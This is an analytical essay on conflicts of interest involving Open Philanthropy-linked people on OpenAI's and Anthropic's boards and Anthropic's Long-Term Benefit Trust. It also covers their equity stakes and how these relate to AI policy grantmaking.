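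Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, produced an example of such evidence. In February 2018, around the time Musk left OpenAI's board, Zilis, then an adviser to OpenAI and not yet a director, texted him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". Musk told her to stay "close and friendly" and added that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. The Verge describes no comparable message from Karnofsky in its list of exhibits. This is only mildly reassuring, because the case was about Musk and the lawyers had little reason to search for conversations between Karnofsky and his wife, and because a couple who live together don't need to put such things in writing.

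Karnofsky could have kept every secret and still found it hard to judge what was best for OpenAI. For example, if Anthropic had come close to building very advanced AI first, OpenAI's directors might have had to decide under the merge-and-assist clause whether to join it instead of competing with it. Karnofsky would have been judging his wife's company, with her shares in both companies at stake. There is no sign that the board discussed this in 2021, when Anthropic was new and small.

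Corporate governance experts tend to think that a director in this position has to leave the board. Nell Minow, speaking about AI company boards in general, told Fortune (2023) that such conflicts "are unlikely to be mitigated with recusal from particular briefings or votes". Karnofsky's case was extreme because AI was OpenAI's entire business.

### The reason given for leaving

Karnofsky himself reportedly gave the conflict with Anthropic as his reason for leaving OpenAI's board. The main source is Loeber, whose account does not quote Karnofsky. It was published on 18 November 2023, about two years after Karnofsky left and the day after the board dismissed Altman. A commenter on an online forum also recalled, with some uncertainty, hearing Karnofsky give this explanation in an informal discussion.

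The explanation is very plausible, since it fits the dates and no one seems to have offered a better one. The end of Open Philanthropy's three-year grant in 2020 may have made it easier for Karnofsky to leave the board, but it cannot have been the whole reason, because he stayed for about another year.

Like Karnofsky, Zilis left the board because of a competing company and not because of a relationship alone. She had twins with Musk in 2021, and this became public in 2022 (Fortune, 2026), but she remained a director until March 2023. That February, she told a friend in a text message shown at the trial that she had to resign and that Musk's "effort", his new AI venture, had become well known. A careful critic would have asked Karnofsky to leave sooner after the competitor appeared, though a strict critic of OpenAI might have expected him to stay on this board even longer.

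### How Helen Toner came to the board

Toner joined OpenAI's board on 8 September 2021. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which was a large Open Philanthropy grantee. OpenAI (2021) mentioned in its announcement that she had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy while at Open Philanthropy. It did not mention Karnofsky or say that Toner was replacing anyone.

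Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner to take his seat. She had a history at Open Philanthropy, OpenAI's website removed his name and added hers at about the same time, and his seat seemed permanent. The first two points offer some support, but the third is probably wrong because the published deal with Open Philanthropy lasted only three years. A reader of Loeber's essay pointed this out and argued that Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but could not have forced the board to accept her.

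At least one later online profile of Toner states, without giving a source, that Karnofsky invited her to replace him. He probably at least recommended her, since he was leaving, he knew her work, and she shared his concern about the long-term risks of AI. But Altman and Brockman both welcomed her publicly, and Altman praised her emphasis on safety. Claims that Karnofsky installed her by himself, or that she took instructions from Open Philanthropy, are speculation.

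If Karnofsky recommended Toner, he was using his influence at OpenAI one last time while his wife was running a competitor. That does not make Toner a bad choice. The other directors may well have considered his suggestion and then made up their own minds. Still, a careful board would have looked at several candidates and kept him out of the final decision. How the board chose her is not public.

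Toner's arrival on OpenAI's board ended the personal conflict, because she was not married to anyone at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also no longer had a formal tie to OpenAI, since it had neither a grant in progress nor a staff member on the board.

Open Philanthropy probably still had less formal influence at OpenAI. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, were both on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Loeber described as mostly funded by Open Philanthropy. One of the other four advisers worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber thought these ties made the two women's votes too predictable for a board as small as OpenAI's. That seems too strong, because people can share a funder and a worry about AI and still disagree about how to run a company. But Open Philanthropy could expect Toner to care about many of the things it had sent Karnofsky to argue for.

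Four years later, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked Sutskever about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, then Open Philanthropy's association with Karnofsky, and then Karnofsky's marriage. Sutskever had served on the board with both Toner and Karnofsky, but said he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy. He may have forgotten, but his answer is slight evidence that her colleagues did not think of her as the funder's representative.

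### The complaint that the seat went too easily

Some people who worry about AI risk think instead that the 2017 grant was a reasonable bet and that the mistake was losing the board seat that came with it. One forum commenter called the seat probably one of the most important assets of the AI safety community and its allies, and was surprised that they had made so little effort to keep it. By this commenter's count, the share of OpenAI's board on the side of AI safety fell from about half at the start of 2023 to none a year later.

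This is mostly unfair as a criticism of what Karnofsky did in 2021. He could not reasonably stay, and his apparent successor had similar concerns. If the safety-minded side still held half the board in early 2023, it had kept its position after he left. It lost that position when Toner and McCauley left the board after Altman's dismissal.

The complaint is stronger if it is about 2017 or 2020. Open Philanthropy could have asked for a lasting right to name a director when OpenAI was still a nonprofit that needed donors. By the time the grant ended, Open Philanthropy's bargaining position was much weaker. OpenAI had written in 2019 that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, so another $30 million would not have made much difference.

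A permanent right to appoint one of OpenAI's directors would also have had a serious drawback, because it would have given Open Philanthropy a say in governing two competitors at once. Moskovitz was an investor in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board for a time. Replacing Karnofsky with another Open Philanthropy employee would have ended the conflict created by his marriage, but not this one.

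Safety researchers have since regained a place in OpenAI's governance without Open Philanthropy paying for it. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. He also joined its committee overseeing safety and security practices across OpenAI, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

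## Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board and the trustees who elect its directors

Luke Muehlhauser had a conflict of interest because he sat on Anthropic's board while leading AI policy grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, whose grantees wanted to change the rules for AI companies. Unlike Karnofsky, he had no known relatives at Anthropic.

### What is public about his appointment

Much less is public about Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board than about Karnofsky's at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy made no grant tied to Muehlhauser's seat, so it had no grant page on which to explain why one of its officials was on the board.

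Muehlhauser was a director by 2023, when press coverage named the board's members. The date he joined and any pay or shares he received from Anthropic are not public. His background suggests the company wanted him more for his views on risk than for business experience. According to Open Philanthropy, he had earlier been a research analyst there, working on subjects from forecasting to animal consciousness.

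Outsiders have inferred that shareholders controlled Muehlhauser's seat in 2023, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust could then elect only one director, and he was not that director. His seat was due to pass to the trust in July 2024. It is unclear which shareholders chose him.

It is also unclear whether Muehlhauser represented Open Philanthropy on the board or served as an individual. One forum writer who had studied Anthropic's governance had a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy could fill the seat until the trust took it over. Legally this would have made little difference, because directors owe loyalty to the company regardless of who appointed them. But a right to name a director would have given Open Philanthropy a voice at Anthropic even after Muehlhauser left. Nobody from Open Philanthropy replaced him, so either it had no such right or it chose not to use it.

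### One vote out of four

Anthropic's board had four members in 2023: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Muehlhauser and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The fifth seat belonged to the trust and was empty.

The other three directors could outvote Muehlhauser on an ordinary question. He and Razavi together could hold the Amodeis to a 2–2 tie. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the company's charter as of October 2026 has the chief executive break ties unless he has a conflict of interest in the vote. If the same rule applied in 2023, the Amodeis could win any ordinary vote on which they agreed.

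Muehlhauser's vote mattered more when a decision needed a larger majority. loops writes that earlier versions of the charter required some decisions to be approved by either one particular director, apparently Razavi, or 61% of the board. With four directors, 61% meant three votes, so if Razavi refused, the Amodeis would have needed Muehlhauser's vote. An unpublished agreement lists those decisions, and it is unclear whether the clause was in force in 2023.

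The charter also required the votes of at least 75% of the board to change the trust's powers, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outsider's 2024 reading of the charter. With four directors, that again meant three votes, so Muehlhauser and one other director could have blocked a change.

Muehlhauser had much less power than the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. He and Razavi could not have removed Dario Amodei without the support of Dario's sister, Daniela, unless Dario stayed out of the vote.

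A director can still have considerable influence without winning votes. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to send the board and the trust quarterly reports on how well it was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies. Muehlhauser could question the executives about those reports, argue for delaying a model or resign in protest. This access may have mattered more than the vote to someone worried about AI risk, but it also made the seat harder to combine with Muehlhauser's other job.

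Muehlhauser's vote would have mattered more if the fifth seat had been filled, because a director chosen by the trust could have joined him and Razavi to outvote the Amodeis 3–2. In late 2023 the trust already had the right to fill that seat, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*. But Anthropic announced the trust's first director, Jay Kreps, in the same statement as Muehlhauser's departure, so the two had little or no time to serve together.

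### A grant that would cost Anthropic money

A hypothetical case shows how Muehlhauser's duties could conflict. Suppose that in early 2024 a policy group asked his team at Open Philanthropy for $2 million to campaign for a rule requiring AI companies to give outside testers 60 days with each model before releasing it. Each day of delay would cost Anthropic $500,000 in sales, so the rule would probably cost it $30 million per model.

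As a grantmaker, he has to judge whether the campaign would do more for safety than anything else he could fund with $2 million, and as a director, what Anthropic should do. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, he can consider public safety and could honestly advise the board to accept the loss. But the other directors might decide to oppose the rule, perhaps because foreign competitors would not have to follow it. He would then be helping to govern a company that was lobbying against a campaign he had recommended for funding.

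His board papers could make this worse. If they showed that Anthropic already gives outside testers 50 days, the rule would add only 10 days and cost the company $5 million, while a competitor that allowed 10 days would have to wait another 50. The rule, which had looked expensive for Anthropic, would now look like an advantage. Muehlhauser could not forget the testing schedule, and he could not tell his colleagues at Open Philanthropy about it because it is confidential.

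Either decision would look bad. If he turned the group down, it could suspect him of trying to save Anthropic $30 million. If he recommended the grant, the competitor could complain that an Anthropic director had used charitable money to slow it down. He might have had excellent reasons for either decision, but he could not have fully explained them without revealing the board's confidential information.

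Muehlhauser could have handed the request to a colleague, but that would have helped only a little if the colleague reported to him. He would also still have been setting the priorities that determine which groups think it worth applying. The problem arises with proposals that would change what Anthropic is allowed to do or how much that costs, which are some of the most important an AI policy funder considers. Many other AI policy grants, such as one for a history of arms control, would not raise this problem.

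### Why he left in May 2024

Anthropic said Muehlhauser resigned because he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. According to a summary by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, Muehlhauser himself said he resigned because the seat conflicted with that work and with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. The two explanations are compatible, but Anthropic's did not mention the conflict.

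Mowshowitz did not think there was a conflict. He argued that something might be very wrong at Anthropic if sitting on its board was incompatible with arguing for strong regulation, or if the company thought doing both looked bad. He accepted that there could be more to the story, but thought outsiders had to be sceptical.

A commenter on an online forum was also puzzled. The commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy funded very few groups that pushed for particular policies, and that most of those groups wanted things Anthropic supported anyway, such as research on how to evaluate AI models and more money for NIST, the US government's standards agency. The commenter also saw no sign that Open Philanthropy had changed its approach to policy around the time Muehlhauser left the board.

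Mowshowitz is right that a company that says it wants good regulation should not mind having a director who promotes it. But he treats the conflict of interest as a disagreement between Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, and it can exist even when the two agree. In the hypothetical case, recommending the grant was awkward because the rule might have suited Anthropic. If Open Philanthropy mostly funded policies that Anthropic liked, outsiders had more reason to wonder whether the company had influenced the choice. Grantees arguing for those policies would have had to explain why their funder's head of AI policy grants sat on the board of a company that stood to benefit.

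The interests of AI companies and campaigners for stricter rules also diverged soon afterwards. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The amendments would have narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Some groups worried about AI risk were campaigning for the bill. If Muehlhauser had still been a director, he would have shared responsibility for Anthropic's position while deciding which policy groups to fund.

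Karnofsky made a similar argument about himself that year. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking, but that confusion about this was still a significant problem. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company.

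Mowshowitz objected, more convincingly, that Muehlhauser may have given up the wrong job. He thought the Anthropic seat was more important, even though most directors serve very part time. The forum commenter agreed, and added that Open Philanthropy could fairly easily have found someone with similar beliefs to run its policy grants. The objection is serious because seats on the boards of leading AI companies are rare. But Muehlhauser gave up less than it appears, because his seat was due to pass to the trust about two months later. He could have stayed longer only if the trustees had wanted to keep him, and it is not publicly known whether anyone raised that possibility.

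How long he stayed is harder to defend. If the two jobs were incompatible in May 2024, they were probably also incompatible in 2023, when he held both. He may have thought the conflict manageable until Open Philanthropy's policy work reached a certain size, but the reason Mowshowitz reported does not explain what had changed.

### Who took his seat

The trust appointed Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, to the empty fifth seat, though readers of the May 2024 announcement could easily have thought he was replacing Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser's seat then became vacant, so the board still had four members.

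Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings almost certainly took Muehlhauser's seat in 2025. Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the trust had appointed both Kreps and Hastings. Once Hastings joined, the company listed five directors for five seats, and Muehlhauser's seat had been the only vacancy.

Some people on the forums had wanted a safety-focused director to replace Muehlhauser. One guessed that Open Philanthropy wanted to distance itself from Anthropic, and thought giving up the seat was a mistake. That criticism could be fair for the two months before July 2024, if Open Philanthropy had the right to name a successor. After that, the trustees were responsible for leaving the seat empty for most of a year and for choosing a business executive to fill it.

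### The first five trustees and the funder

The trustees can elect and remove the directors in the trust's seats, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves, though Morley and colleagues write that they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Anthropic's leaders chose the original five trustees, who would later elect directors to supervise those same leaders.

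| Trustee | Position when appointed | Time on the trust | Circumstances of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | Still serving |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
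| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 to December 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 | Job at Anthropic |
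| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | Since October 2026 | Still serving |

Each of the first five trustees had some link to Open Philanthropy or to the organisations around it. Robinson's was the closest. He had worked at Open Philanthropy, and while he was a trustee he became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's grants. The funder's main donor had invested in Anthropic, whose directors Robinson was helping to elect.

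Christiano had been one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, but his ties to Anthropic's leadership may have been the greater conflict of interest. As a trustee, he helped choose the directors who would supervise Dario Amodei, his former housemate and colleague.

The other three links were weaker. Shah had worked at GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew. Bahl's charity, Evidence Action, had received money from Good Ventures on GiveWell's advice. Matheny had been the founding director of Helen Toner's centre at Georgetown, and Open Philanthropy funded both the centre and RAND. These links made the trustees likely to share some of Open Philanthropy's concerns, but gave it no power to tell them how to vote.

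The trustees' choices are the best available evidence of whether those ties mattered. They chose Kreps and then Hastings, neither of whom had any known connection to Open Philanthropy. When Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment, only Shah, Bahl and Robinson were left on the trust, and they had soon gained control of Muehlhauser's empty seat as well. Open Philanthropy could hardly have hoped for a friendlier group if it had wanted another of its own people on the board.

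### Why Matheny and Christiano left

Matheny stepped down as a trustee in December 2023, which Anthropic later said was "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy-related initiatives. RAND is a research organisation that advises governments, and its work includes AI policy. If RAND had recommended a rule that suited Anthropic, critics could have pointed out that Matheny, RAND's chief executive, helped choose Anthropic's directors.

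Matheny's departure counts against the view that Muehlhauser was oversensitive. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which pays them only for their time, and Matheny did not vote on the company's business. He still thought the appearance of a conflict was reason enough to leave. Muehlhauser, who had a vote on the board, came to the same conclusion five months later.

Christiano stepped down as a trustee in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body set up to test advanced AI models. He had less choice about leaving, because an official there could hardly assess Anthropic's models impartially while helping to choose its directors.

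The two resignations dealt with the conflicts but left the trust without its leading specialists on AI risk. Of the remaining trustees, Shah and Bahl ran global health and development organisations, and Robinson ran an effective altruism organisation. The trust did not fill either place until Fontaine joined in 2025. According to Anthropic, his experience was in national security and foreign policy.

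### More seats and new trustees

The trust gained power as it lost members. At first it could elect one of the five directors. TIME reported in May 2024 that this would rise to two in July and three in November. The charter scheduled the third seat for 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The November date implies that the board made that determination in about March 2024, so Anthropic's fundraising brought the trust's majority forward by two and a half years.

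The trustees were slow to use this power. Anthropic did not announce that directors appointed by the trust were a majority until April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the board had seven seats, and by loops's count the trust elected four of them. Kreps resigned the next month, which left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, with Dario Amodei able to break most ties. Kreps's seat was still vacant in early October.

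The trust's influence has always been indirect. A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even after appointing a majority of the board. The directors it elects could ordinarily do so, but they owe their loyalty to Anthropic and need not do what the trustees want.

Shareholders can also limit the trust. A large enough majority can change its terms without the trustees' consent, as Morley and colleagues explain. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic kept the trust's right to elect most directors but planned to give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

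Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the current members as Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one place vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is largely fair, though Bernanke has endorsed a book warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

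The change in membership has made the trust more independent of Open Philanthropy. But in 2023 Open Philanthropy funded so much of the work on AI risk that most experts in the field had some connection to it. Avoiding the funder's friends and grantees therefore made it harder to find trustees who had spent years studying how AI systems might escape human control.

Cuéllar's short term as a trustee raised a separate concern about the trust's independence from Anthropic itself. He had led the Carnegie Endowment while Karnofsky worked there. He became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to be Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports. When he joined the trust, he planned to return to Stanford University that summer, which suggests that Anthropic's job offer came later. Trustees own no shares in the company, but one who might want to work there still has a reason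 to please its executives. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee.

No current trustee is known to work for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, but two have looser ties to it. Shah once worked at GiveWell, and Fontaine's think tank has received Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI. Neither Bernanke nor Stubbs has a known tie to the funder. The most obvious remaining link is through Karnofsky, who is not a trustee but now works at Anthropic, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out.

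## Shares in the AI companies and grants for AI policy

Open Philanthropy has funded research and advocacy on how governments should regulate AI, while people close to it owned shares whose value depends partly on that regulation. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky's wife had equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Since 2023 critics have argued that the funder's policy work protects the two companies. Karnofsky thinks the policies he favours would mostly make the shares worth less.

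### Moskovitz's money in Anthropic

The amount Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million first round is not public. In a statement to Politico, quoted in Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), he promised that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said both his investment and his gifts to nonprofits were meant to address safety and security problems as powerful AI came to market.

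He and Tuna later moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). That figure predates Anthropic's 2026 funding round and stock market listing, so any shares the vehicle still holds are probably worth much more now.

The move addresses most of the couple's personal interest, because a nonprofit cannot simply hand its profits back to them. It does less to address the interest of the organisation they fund. If the returns eventually pay for grants, a fall in Anthropic's share price would mean fewer grants. A 10% fall in a $500 million stake would cost $50 million. That is small for a funder that was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), but the loss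 would be larger if the stake were worth more.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, Moskovitz said he was an observer on Anthropic's board. Board observers can normally attend meetings but not vote. Open Philanthropy's main funder could therefore still listen to the board's discussions more than a year after Muehlhauser left it. Observers usually owe the company confidentiality but not a director's duty of loyalty, so Moskovitz did not have Muehlhauser's divided duties, but he did have inside knowledge of a company that his grantees might want to regulate.

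He was also an active funder. He told Stratechery that he had sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers about AI but had lacked the time to argue his side. He stepped down as Asana's chief executive partly to have more time for such questions.

Open Philanthropy itself is not known to have made a grant to Anthropic. Bordelon, who was looking for links between the two, reported Moskovitz's investment, Muehlhauser's board seat and Karnofsky's marriage, but no grant. This is fairly good evidence that it had made none by late 2023.

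In 2016, the year before the $30 million grant to OpenAI, Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company, Asana. Adam D'Angelo later sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana. Moskovitz has also said that two leading AI labs, which he did not name, are Asana customers. These ties gave him reasons to stay on good terms with the labs, but there is no evidence that the Asana investment influenced the grant. Open Philanthropy passed over Vicarious when it chose which labs to work with in 2017, even though Moskovitz had been an investor in the company since 2012, so his shares did not decide that choice.

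### What an 80% pledge leaves

Karnofsky's household had a larger personal stake. In 2023 he wrote that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity and none of her OpenAI equity. The pledge was not legally binding, and he said she might pledge more if there were a compelling reason. In January 2026, all seven of Anthropic's co-founders pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Their public group pledge is harder to abandon quietly than the one Karnofsky described.

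Anthropic's October 2026 filing showed how much money this involved. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each co-founder had about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. Daniela Amodei's 241,408,940 shares were worth $14.2 billion at $58.90 each, the split-adjusted price in that spring's private funding round. Lichtenberg also valued her holding using a $2 trillion valuation for the whole company, which Wall Street estimates suggested it would have when it listed.

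| Price used | Whole holding | 80% for charity | 20% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 a share | $14.2 billion | $11.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Company worth $2 trillion | $28.5 billion | $22.8 billion | $5.7 billion |

The pledge therefore removes most of the household's financial interest but leaves a very large one. At the lower price, a law that reduced Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the household about $28 million on the shares it planned to keep. It would also cost the charities about $114 million, and someone who cares about them might mind that loss just as much.

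These figures are rough because investors in the private round bought shares with extra rights, and the co-founders have to pay to exercise some of their stock options. The filing listed all seven as sellers in the public offering but left blank how many shares each would sell.

Giving the shares away also costs a founder less than the table suggests. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that donors can deduct the full market value of donated stock from their income and avoid the capital gains tax they would have owed if they had sold it first.

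Karnofsky now has a financial interest of his own. His wife's total included about 264,500 options and stock units that belonged to him, presumably from his job at Anthropic. At $58.90 each, they would be worth almost $16 million before the cost of exercising the options. This is much less than his wife's holding, but he would still have a financial interest if she gave away all her shares.

### Why his wife kept the shares

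When Karnofsky announced his move to the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, a commenter on an online forum guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development. The commenter asked whether he was doing anything about this, such as selling the equity. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not currently plan to sell all of it.

He correctly pointed out that the decision was hers, so it would have been unfair to blame him for not selling. But readers still need to know what the household owns to judge how far to trust his policy advice.

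Karnofsky also wrote that the equity had important voting rights, so selling or donating all of it could affect how Anthropic was governed. In 2024 that was a good reason to keep the equity for anyone who trusted the founders more than the likely buyers of their shares, but it has become much weaker since. Before going public, Anthropic planned to attach the founders' 50.1% of the votes to a single special share with no right to profits, held by a company the seven founders had set up. Unless the founders have agreed among themselves to keep a minimum number of ordinary shares, Daniela Amodei could sell nearly all of hers and still have a say in how the special share votes.

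People who donate shares can keep the right to vote them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two agreements that let Dario Amodei vote shares held by charities.

Finally, Karnofsky argued that selling would make little difference to his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president. He was right that the marriage was enough to create a conflict, but a spouse's career and several billion dollars together are a stronger reason to oppose a law than the career alone.

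None of this explains why Daniela Amodei kept her OpenAI equity. She had left the company in 2020, and her stake is unlikely to have carried significant voting power. Giving it up would have ended the household's financial interest in OpenAI. She may have had few chances to sell, since OpenAI was private, but she could have pledged to donate the proceeds. The size of her stake is not public, and it is not known whether she still has it.

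### Paying for AI policy work in Washington

By late 2025 Open Philanthropy had given more than $580 million to build the field of AI safety, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Only part of that went to policy work, but it had a large effect for its size in Washington because few people in government knew much about AI. The largest recipient was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where Toner worked. It received $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. RAND, which Matheny led, received more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

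The most controversial grant was much smaller. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government and think tanks and pays their salaries. American law allows this, and other organisations run similar programmes. Bordelon found Horizon fellows in the offices of three senators who were leading the Senate's work on AI. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked in the office of a fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI.

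Critics told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic made this improper. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was more worried about the laws themselves. Raji argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing system and that it would entrench the largest ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

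Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it was wrong to think the funder, its donors or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". He said Open Philanthropy had not helped to choose, train or place the fellows. He also said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the OpenAI grant had been for safety work and was not an investment. The grant was for general support, which is broader than safety work.

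Levine's answer about motives did not address Stretton's criticism, which would apply even if everyone involved had excellent motives. There was also some evidence against the claim that nobody screened applicants for their beliefs. Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued a range of views.

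The critics' case also had a gap, because none of them pointed to a clause that a Horizon fellow had written into a bill to suit Anthropic or OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023), in a Fortune newsletter about the story, described the funder's influence as covert, which was too strong because Horizon published on its website where many of its fellows worked. But people in Congress could easily have missed that the fellows' original funder had links to companies their bills would affect.

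### How a regulation could change the value of the shares

Raji and Levine disagreed about who would bear the cost of licensing. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would fall on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and give an advantage to start-ups whose less dangerous systems were exempt.

If a licence cost every AI company $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual sales would spend 0.5% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million in sales would spend half. That would protect the big companies, as Raji feared. But if only companies training models at a cost of more than $500 million needed the licence, the start-up would pay nothing, as Levine said, until it tried to build a model that could compete with the leading ones.

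Levine was therefore probably right about small companies that use AI in modest ways, and Raji about new competitors at the top of the industry. Those competitors matter more to Anthropic's shareholders, but a licensing requirement could still hurt the shareholders badly if the government delayed or refused Anthropic's licence. The effect on the share price would depend on details that are usually settled late in the drafting of a law.

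Other policies have more predictable effects on the companies. A pause in developing advanced AI would almost certainly reduce the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, since investors are paying for models that do not exist yet. Limits on advanced chip sales to China probably help both companies by holding back Chinese competitors, though they could also annoy the chipmakers the companies depend on. Moskovitz told Stratechery that his side was "certainly" involved in policy on chip exports, but that most of its other policy efforts had made no progress.

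That is awkward for the funder, because its best-known success may also have benefited its main donor's shares. But the controls had many other supporters. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that national security hawks also see them as a way to limit China's military use of AI, which is a reason to support them even for people with no shares in any AI company.

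Karnofsky claimed in 2024 that the things he advocated would "almost universally" reduce the value of the equity he was exposed to, if they affected it at all. He also said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. If he meant that, he was willing to see his household lose a large amount of money.

His claim is plausible for strict rules but less so for safety standards, which he was working on in 2023. He wanted companies to adopt these voluntarily at first, perhaps with government enforcement later. Standards that Anthropic already meets cost it little and could be expensive for a competitor. Politicians might also see voluntary standards as a reason not to pass a tougher law. The share price would then be lower than with no rules but higher than under the tougher law.

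This makes bias hard to detect. Somebody with billions of dollars in AI shares might sincerely support regulation and still find reasons to prefer milder rules. Karnofsky did not spend his time campaigning for the pause he said he would choose. He may well have thought it had no chance of happening, which is a good reason to work on something else. An outsider can't tell how much the shares influenced his choice.

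### When grantees and Anthropic disagreed

Some Open Philanthropy grantees pushed for licensing advanced AI, which Anthropic opposed. This is evidence against the view that the grants served the company. In April 2023, the month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for research on AI risk, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing plan. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished, and that funders had no influence on its recommendations. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had also funded, recommended it publicly.

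In June 2023 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The disagreement continued after Matheny, who promoted licensing, became one of Anthropic's trustees that year.

This is good evidence that the grantees were not taking instructions from Anthropic, but weaker evidence that licensing would have hurt the company. Clark objected, much as Raji did, that licences would favour some companies over others, and in 2023 Anthropic was still small enough to worry about being left out. Altman had urged Congress to require licences, so the grantees who disagreed with Anthropic were agreeing with OpenAI, in which Karnofsky's household also had equity.

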